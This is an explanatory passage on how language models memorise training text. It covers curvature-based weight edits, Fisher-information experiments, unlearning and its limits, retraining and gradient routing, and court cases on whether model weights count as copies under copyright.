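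Other estimates are lower than 3.6 bits per weight. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.78 for small transformers that had to memorise random labels, and an earlier estimate based on factual knowledge was about 2. Lemley and Cooper also warn against applying a result from small models to commercial ones. But using 0.78 in the example would only lower the average from 1.9 bits per document to 0.4, so the conclusion doesn't depend on the exact figure.

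### Separating memorised text by curvature

Bits measure how much text a model has memorised, but not where it is stored. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues found in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025) that memorised text relies more than other text on certain directions in the weights, and that removing these directions stops most recitation. Each direction is a pattern of changes across many weights, so this does not mean that the text is stored in only a few weights.

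The method relies on the difference between the curvature of the loss for one passage and its average over many passages. A model's loss on a memorised passage is sharply curved, because a small change to the relevant weights stops the model from reciting it. But each passage is sensitive to a different direction in the weights. Suppose there are 1,000 memorised passages, each with a curvature of 100 along a private direction that affects only that passage, and 5 along a direction that all of them share. Averaged over the passages, the curvature is 5 along the shared direction but only 100 / 1,000 = 0.1 along each private one. The average curvature is therefore 50 times lower along a private direction than along the shared one, although for the passage itself it is 20 times higher.

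Merullo and colleagues used this to edit OLMo-2-7B:

1. They estimated the average curvature with K-FAC, using about 20 million tokens of training text.
2. They split the MLP weight matrices into components, each of which reads one direction in the layer's input and writes one direction in its output.
3. They ranked the components by curvature, kept the top ones until these made up 60% of the total, and set the rest to zero.

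The edit changes two of the three MLP matrices in layers 23, 24 and 25 of the model's 32 layers. The edit itself needs no list of texts to remove, although the researchers used memorised passages to choose the layers and settings.

For comparison, they also tested Balanced Subnet, an unlearning method that switches off individual weights and has to train on examples of the text to be removed, and a simpler edit that drops the weakest components of each matrix without measuring curvature. They tested all three on memorised passages from the training data and on famous historical quotations, which none of the methods had used:

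| | Unedited | Balanced Subnet | Curvature edit | Simpler edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training passages recited exactly | 99.9% | 6.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Quotations recited exactly | 99.9% | 60.0% | 16.1% | 17.5% |
| Quotations recited at least nearly exactly | 100% | 79.0% | 23.8% | 30.4% |
| Perplexity on ordinary text | 19.0 | 23.6 | 22.8 | 22.5 |

Balanced Subnet suppressed passages similar to the ones it had trained on but left most of the quotations, while the curvature edit worked on both. The simpler edit did almost as well, so these results are only modest evidence that curvature is the best way to choose components. In a model with 1 billion weights, the curvature edit had a clearer lead, leaving 27.7% of quotations compared with 39.6%.

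All three edits made the model worse at ordinary text. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, and the curvature edit raised it by 20%. The damage to other abilities was uneven:

| Task | Score after the curvature edit, as a share of the original |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions answered from memory | 74–86% |
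| Arithmetic and other mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

In one word problem about sheep, the edited model followed the same steps as the original but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Accuracy on common kinds of facts, such as a country's largest city, barely fell, while accuracy on companies' chief executives fell by 78%.

Merullo and colleagues don't know whether the model had memorised its arithmetic or computed it with precise mechanisms used for few texts. Either would have low average curvature. The method therefore removes rarely used directions, and memorised text is only part of what depends on them. It also can't match directions to individual documents.

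A test on images gave a cleaner result, because the researchers knew exactly what the model had to memorise. They trained a classifier with random labels on 10% of its images. The edit cut the share of these images given the memorised label from 81.6% to 3.5%, and raised the share given the true label from 10.5% to 66.5%. Accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%.

### Which layers, and which data

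In *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on a small image classifier by calculating each layer's Fisher information exactly, without the K-FAC approximation. Fisher information measures how sensitive a model's predictions are to small changes in its weights. For ordinary classifiers and language models, it equals the Gauss–Newton curvature that influence functions use.

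In one experiment, researchers added 500 images of pure noise with random labels to the 50,000 photographs in CIFAR-10, so the classifier could learn the noise images only by memorising them. When they kept only the 45 or so most sensitive directions in the first layer, accuracy on photographs stayed near its maximum, but accuracy on the noise images fell below 30%. In the last layer, both accuracies rose together as the researchers kept more directions, so no choice of directions there could separate the two.

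The data used to calculate the Fisher information also mattered. In another test, 10% of the photographs had wrong labels. In one of the later layers, the memorised labels separated well when the calculation used only correctly labelled photographs, but much less well when it included the mislabelled ones. This is a difficulty in practice, because a developer who already knew which examples were correctly labelled would have solved much of the problem.

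Removing memorised directions can also restore a skill. A small transformer first learnt to solve new regression problems from examples in its input, then lost some of that ability as it memorised the problems in its training data. Removing the memorised directions from one MLP layer restored about half of the lost ability.

These models were tiny, but the results from them help explain why Merullo and colleagues had to search for the right layers. Bernstein and colleagues call this kind of edit "de-memorization" and distinguish it from unlearning, because it weakens memorised material in general and can't remove one chosen item.

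### Unlearning after training

Unlearning is an attempt to remove chosen data from a trained model. Developers usually start with a forget set of text to remove and a retain set of text the model should still handle well. They then train the model to have a high loss on the forget set and a low loss on the retain set. Some methods adjust all the weights, while others, such as Balanced Subnet, learn which weights to switch off.

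Raising the loss on a text is a training step in reverse, so it has the same side effects. In the six-weight layer from the first worked example, reversing the step would shift the outputs for the overlapping input (2, 0, 1) by +0.025 and −0.05, even if the model had learned the original outputs from another document. The retain set protects the model's outputs only for the text it covers. After Balanced Subnet was applied, the model mostly produced nonsense when given memorised text, and sometimes did so for ordinary text.

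A good test of unlearning checks several things:

- whether the model still recites the forget set, including versions with a few words changed
- whether it recites related text that the method did not train on
- how well it does on other tasks, especially closely related ones
- whether the text returns after a change to the prompt or further training

Many methods score much better on the forget set than on other tests. Merullo and colleagues cite experiments by Huang and colleagues (2024), who changed the position of the prompts after unlearning. The average exact match with the original text grew from 19 to 35 tokens for one method and from 23 to 36 for another. The newer methods reproduced less of the text, but their matches also roughly doubled in length, from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens for the curvature edit and from 4.6 to 9.8 for Balanced Subnet.

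Memorised text can survive unlearning because a model may stop producing it without losing the information needed to produce it. Suppose a model has memorised a 50-token passage, and unlearning cuts the probability of the first token from 99% to 0.1% but leaves the other 49 unchanged. The model will almost never produce the passage from the start, but anyone who supplies the first token will get the rest. In practice, the suppression is spread over more of the passage, but further training can still undo it.

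Lemley and Cooper cite a 2026 study in which fine-tuning a model on some books made it reproduce other books from its original training. Merullo and colleagues also expect memorised text to resurface after further training, and don't claim to have removed it fully. An output filter is an even weaker form of removal because it doesn't change the weights. Lemley and Cooper consider it "very difficult, perhaps even impossible" to remove information entirely from an existing model.

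### Retraining and confining data

The most reliable way to remove a document's influence is to train a new model without it, so that none of the model's updates come from that document. This takes as much computation as the original training. The new model may still learn the same text from copies, quotations or reviews, so anyone who wants a book removed has to find those as well.

Developers can reduce the computation needed for later removal by dividing the data among several models, training them separately and combining their predictions. With ten equal parts, deleting a document means retraining one model on a tenth of the data. Dai and Gifford's diffusion ensembles use the same principle, but the affected models are switched off instead of retrained. Each model learns from only part of the data, which is a serious drawback for language models that depend on scale.

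Another option, called gradient routing, keeps a single model but reserves some weights for chosen data. When the model trains on that data, the developer blocks updates to all the other weights. Suppose the developer reserves the two weights leading out of the third input in the six-weight layer. The same training step would then change only those two, from 0.80 to 0.795 and from −0.60 to −0.590. To remove the chosen data later, the developer deletes the reserved weights.

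Reserving weights for particular data lets a developer know roughly where its influence is stored, but the developer has to choose and label the data before training. An unlabelled copy will change the shared weights as usual. The reserved weights also affect the model's outputs during training, and therefore the gradients for the other weights, unless the developer switches them off for other data. Some indirect influence can therefore remain after the developer deletes the reserved weights.

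| Approach | When the developer must plan for it | Cost of a removal | What may remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearning | After training | A short extra training run | Text that a new prompt or more training can bring back |
| Retraining from scratch | After training | A full training run | Copies and quotations elsewhere in the data |
| Separate models | Before training | Retraining one part | Copies in the other parts |
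| Reserved weights | Before training, with labelled data | Almost nothing | Unlabelled copies and indirect effects |

Reserved weights are most suitable for broad categories of data that a developer knows in advance it may want to remove. They are little help to someone who asks for their data to be deleted after the model is finished. Of these options, only retraining without that data can guarantee its removal from an ordinary model. Removing duplicates before training is a sensible precaution in every case, though it will not prevent all memorisation.

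### Do the weights contain a copy?

If a model can recite a book, its weights may count as a copy of the book under copyright law. This would matter even if nobody ever asked the model for the book. A company that publishes the weights could be making a new copy with every download, and a court could in principle order the company to destroy the model.

US law defines a copy as a material object in which a work is "fixed" stably enough for people to perceive or reproduce it. Lemley and Cooper expect courts to apply this definition by asking how easily someone can extract the work from a model. On that test, Llama 3.1 70B probably contains a copy of the first Harry Potter book but not of *Sandman Slim*. If a model outputs a work only once in thousands of attempts, they think it probably doesn't contain a legal copy, even though it has memorised the work in the technical sense. They call this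 conclusion tentative and would prefer a rule based only on what models output. Lemley has represented AI companies in some of these lawsuits.

The Laboratorium (2024), law professor James Grimmelmann's blog, describes a model as a copy of whatever it has memorised, while *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (2026) argues that extracting a work does not prove that the model holds a copy, partly because the user's prompt supplies some of the information. But a prompt of a few lines can't supply 304 pages, so in that case the text must be encoded in the weights. Whether the encoding is a copy is still a legal question, which measuring probabilities can't settle.

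Two European courts reached different answers in November 2025. One of them, the Munich Regional Court, ruled that OpenAI's model contained copies of song lyrics it had memorised, in a case brought by the German music rights society GEMA. Lemley and Cooper report that the Munich decision is under appeal.

The High Court in London ruled against Getty Images in its case over the image generator Stable Diffusion. The judge wrote that "the Model itself does not store any of those Copyright Works" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2025). But according to the law firm Burges Salmon, Getty had not claimed that it did. Getty argued that a model can be an "infringing copy" without storing the work, because making the model in the UK would have infringed copyright. The ruling is therefore weak guidance for a case with clear evidence of memorisation. Getty received permission to appeal in December 2025 (Tobitt,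 2025), and Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* describes the case going to the Court of Appeal in 2026.

No US court had decided whether a model's weights are a copy when Lemley and Cooper wrote. Two district courts had found that training language models on copyrighted books was fair use, a defence that could also cover copies inside a model. But on 29 September 2026, a federal appeals court upheld a finding of infringement against Ross Intelligence for training a legal research service on Thomson Reuters material, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides With Thomson Reuters In Battle Over AI Training* (2026). That dispute did not concern copies in the weights. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* notes that the court also stressed that this was not a generative AI case.
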